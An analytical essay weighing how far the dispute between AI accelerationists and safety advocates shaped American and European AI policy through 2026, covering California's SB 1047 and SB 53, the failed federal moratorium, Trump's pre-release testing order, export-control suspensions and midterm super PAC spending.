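The fact that one camp wanted a law doesn't show that the camp got it passed. Better evidence would be a decision that changed soon after the pressure on the decision-maker changed, when little else had. An official's stated reasons also help if they repeat an argument that only one camp makes, although officials can choose their reasons after deciding. If a government with no accelerationists around it makes the same choice as one surrounded by them, the accelerationists probably weren't necessary.

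At least four other causes could produce the same laws. AI companies have money and usually want fewer obligations. Fear of China can discourage a government from regulating even if its officials have never heard of e/acc. American states and the federal government disagree over who may regulate many subjects besides AI. Officials also react when an AI system does something alarming.

These causes are hard to separate because the same people are often involved in several of them. Marc Andreessen believes in acceleration and invests in companies that regulation would affect, so a victory for his side could be due to his ideas or his money. The most informative cases are those where companies disagreed with one another or a politician did something neither camp would have predicted.

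### California's two bills

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down and hire an outside auditor every year. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, as part of a technology industry lobbying effort that *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes as intense.

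Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, so his message does not read like an accelerationist's. He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, while a large one would face strict standards even for trivial tasks.

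That objection is reasonable, but it probably did not decide the matter. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The two bills differed more in what they required. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it has no audit or shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it, and by then Newsom had received advice from a group of experts he had convened.

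The cost to companies therefore explains the veto better than either camp's view of superintelligence does. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which would give any governor a reason to listen to them. The people warning about catastrophe had more influence on what the legislature discussed. SB 53 requires developers to plan for a model that escapes their control, and a state legislature would probably not have thought of this without years of warnings.

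### Washington against the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted this moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The Senate still removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1, so money and access to the president were not enough to make it law.

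Inside Privacy listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during a night of voting. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

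This was the accelerationists' worst defeat in Congress, but fear of superintelligence played little visible part in it. The Markup (2025) reports that the Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, gave similar reasons in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, adding robocalls and consumer protection. Steve Bannon had also campaigned against the moratorium, but senators could object to it for taking power from the states without sharing his view of transhumanism.

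The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. The 47 Democrats and allied independents needed only four Republicans to defeat the moratorium. Once they had those votes, the remaining Republicans had nothing to gain by supporting it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. The order repeats the argument that America will lose its lead if companies must obey fifty sets of rules. The state law it singles out is Colorado's ban on discrimination by algorithms, which addresses the concerns of people like Timnit Gebru, not those of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

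A president cannot repeal a state law, and states continued to regulate AI. Later that month Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027 large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site. In July 2026 Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Newsom had vetoed an audit requirement in California less than two years before the Illinois law.

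All three states had Democratic governors, who may have seen little political risk in defying Trump. Their laws do not show what a Republican governor would have done under the same pressure.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The clearest evidence that the dispute has influenced AI law comes from an executive order drafted in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Officials then spent weeks drafting the order, under which companies could voluntarily submit their most powerful models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already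 in flight.

Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks feared voluntary testing would work like a licence and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

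This episode meets the first two tests well. The decision changed within a day of the lobbying, and the reasons given were accelerationist. Company interests cannot easily explain the whole episode, because the companies disagreed. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta build advanced models, but so do Anthropic and OpenAI, which had indicated support for the testing. Musk is also hard to place in one camp, since less than two years earlier he had supported SB 1047, a much stricter measure.

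The victory did not last, as Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had worked to revive it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off a decision for ever because the models were getting more powerful. The signed version cut the maximum testing period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else.

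The accelerationists' intervention delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the testing period by up to 60 days. They may not be solely responsible for the shorter period, because AI companies had also complained that 90 days was too long for an industry that releases models so often. Public opinion may have helped the order's supporters, although accounts of how the order came back mention worried executives and officials, not polls. A poll published the day after the cancelled ceremony found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, but it came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such tests.

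The order gives each side something. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by praising the country for refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence. It then directs the National Security Agency to decide, by a classified process, which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. The order does not mention superintelligence or the danger of people losing control of AI. The government would see models 30 days before a company shares them with "other trusted partners", which may happen well before a public release. News reports often said, wrongly, that the 30 days came before the public release.

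### Licensing without a licence

In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department's export bureau had regulated encryption software for decades, but this time it ordered an American company to cut off every foreign national.

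On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a general launch. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that in July officials began deciding which organisations would get early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

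In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice although no law says so. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that a programme is no longer truly voluntary once companies have seen what happens to a company that displeases the government. He adds that Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had condemned as a threat to innovation, regulated companies much less.

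People with very different politics agreed with Conner. The free-market R Street Institute described the Anthropic directive as the preclearance regime that Trump's order had disclaimed. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view by late June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a partial exception, concluding in July that the order broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary cooperation. But it was mainly describing what the order says, and Conner has the better evidence about what officials did. Still, a system that has held up two companies for less than three weeks each is a mild form of licensing.

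An administration that had mocked "doomers" had therefore taken more control over new AI models than any before it. The obvious cause is the hacking ability of Mythos, but the export controls might also have been meant to punish Anthropic. In February, during the quarrel over the company's safeguards on military use, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

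Officials were probably worried about security, because the feud with Anthropic would not explain why they held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But they made a request to OpenAI and issued an order to Anthropic, and in the spring they had blocked Anthropic from sharing Mythos more widely while paying less attention to a similar OpenAI programme. The feud may account for some of that difference.

The dispute may have affected the form of these controls more than their strength. Officials who had promised never to license AI could not easily publish a licensing procedure, with deadlines and a right of appeal, so they intervened case by case. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy". This explanation is plausible, but governments also tend to be secretive about espionage and hacking, and might have been secretive here even without the dispute. In early November, The Information reported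 that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

Trump's public statements have been a poor guide to policy. In September he called the danger a hoax in response to the industry's appeal for a slowdown, then on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he warned foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

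His tone clearly softened after September, but his policy may not have changed, because the controls on new models were already in place when he called the danger a hoax, and setting up a task force does not change the law. His statements are also consistent if he wants to keep the power to stop a dangerous model without being bound by rules about when to use that power.

### Money and the midterms

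The November 2026 elections were the first in which both sides of the AI dispute spent heavily. Committees concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Of the $250 million total often given in headlines, $170 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, which was pursuing its own aims (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

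The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its purpose was partly to punish legislators who push for state rules. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic. Each network runs one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither was trying to make AI a partisan issue.

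The table shows some of the contests in which they competed. The figures for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Accelerationist spending | Pro-regulation spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
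| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

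White puts the South Carolina figure lower, at nearly $4.1 million. The pro-regulation money in North Carolina came from the Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists, and the rest came from Public First.

Almost 30% of the AI committees' nationwide spending went on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. He came second, though his supporters had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have ended Bores's campaign, but the district's next representative will probably vote on AI much as Bores would have.

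In the general election, party mattered far more than AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever side had paid to help or oppose them. A committee that backs a Republican in a strong Democratic year will usually lose, whatever its views on technology. Graham's defeat is a little more suggestive of an AI effect, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, had made AI an issue and called her "Data Center Darline". But nobody has separated the effect of that nickname from the swing against Graham's party.

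Committees can also inflate their record of wins by funding candidates who were certain to win. White found this pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's spending, and Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats. The number of winning candidates is therefore a poor measure of how many votes the money changed.

Voters did act directly against AI by rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. These votes could slow AI down more than a safety framework would, because companies need data centres to train their models. But people can oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise without having an opinion about superintelligence.

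A political committee can influence the law without winning elections, since legislators may avoid a subject if they fear a well-funded opponent. There is little sign of this so far. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, and New York and Illinois still went on to enact their laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators who oppose the industry now have less reason to fear it, though Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

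### The European delay

The European Union provides a rough comparison, because effective accelerationism has never been a force in its politics. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 but proposed one four months later. The proposal would move most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028.

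The Commission's main reason was that the detailed technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. European manufacturers and AI companies had also asked for a delay, and officials worried about falling behind the United States and China. Two of the rival causes, company pressure and international competition, were therefore enough to weaken an AI law in a place where few people had read the accelerationist Beff Jezos. This makes it more likely that California would have narrowed SB 1047 even without accelerationists.

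The Commission postponed rules about jobs and loans but kept the duties on companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and include assessing the risk of losing control of the models. The postponed rules matter most to the researchers who say that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harm. However, these rules were the ones that needed the missing standards, and they applied to far more companies, so the delay does not necessarily support the researchers' complaint.

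The comparison with Europe is limited because both sides of the American dispute lobbied there too. The Future of Life Institute lobbied in Brussels for rules on general-purpose models, so people worried about extinction had some influence. American companies and the Trump administration pressed the EU to regulate less, and some of the people doing so were accelerationists. Europe's example shows that a government can retreat from regulation without a local accelerationist movement, but not what Europe would have done if America had no such movement.

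### Deadlock, extremes or little effect

The states passed three laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models between September 2025 and July 2026. Congress has passed neither a law of this kind nor the moratorium that accelerationists wanted. People who worry about polarisation often say that it stops governments from legislating, and this seems true of Congress, though not of the states. The dispute that has held up Congress is mainly about who should regulate. Accelerationists want federal rules to replace the states' laws, while many supporters of regulation want federal rules in addition to them. The attempt to ban human cloning, which had wide support, failed in a similar way when it became tied to an older argument.

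The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Future* that talk of doom and utopia has distracted legislators from duller matters they should be dealing with, such as job training, procurement and how schools teach writing. He also warns against hasty new laws. The essay appears on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours less regulation. Frazier is right that job training and the other duller matters will affect most people sooner than superintelligence will.

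Frazier offers no measurements, and the record in California counts against him. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. The legislature dealt with other subjects even while the argument about catastrophe was most intense. Frazier could reply that without that argument there would have been more bills, or better ones. Testing that would require comparing how much time legislators spent on each subject in states with a bill like SB 1047 and in states without one.

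Polarised debate has not so far pushed AI law to the extremes that some fear. No legislature has enacted Yudkowsky's proposed ban, and the laws that states have passed mostly require companies to publish their plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws came closest to an extreme law, and the House passed it by a single vote as part of a huge budget bill. At least one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

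Federal AI policy has been more erratic than extreme. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and promised to leave companies alone, but within eighteen months he was deciding when they could release their models. A president can change course this quickly because executive orders do not need votes in Congress, and Trump's successor could do the same.

The camps have had some effect of their own. Accelerationists got an order postponed and its testing period cut, and people who fear catastrophe got state law to address the loss of control over AI. Lobbying over costs, states' rights or alarm about hacking is enough to explain most of the other decisions. That could change when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A federal law that overrode the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be the accelerationists' first major legislative victory, but they would now have to get it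 through two houses with Democratic majorities.
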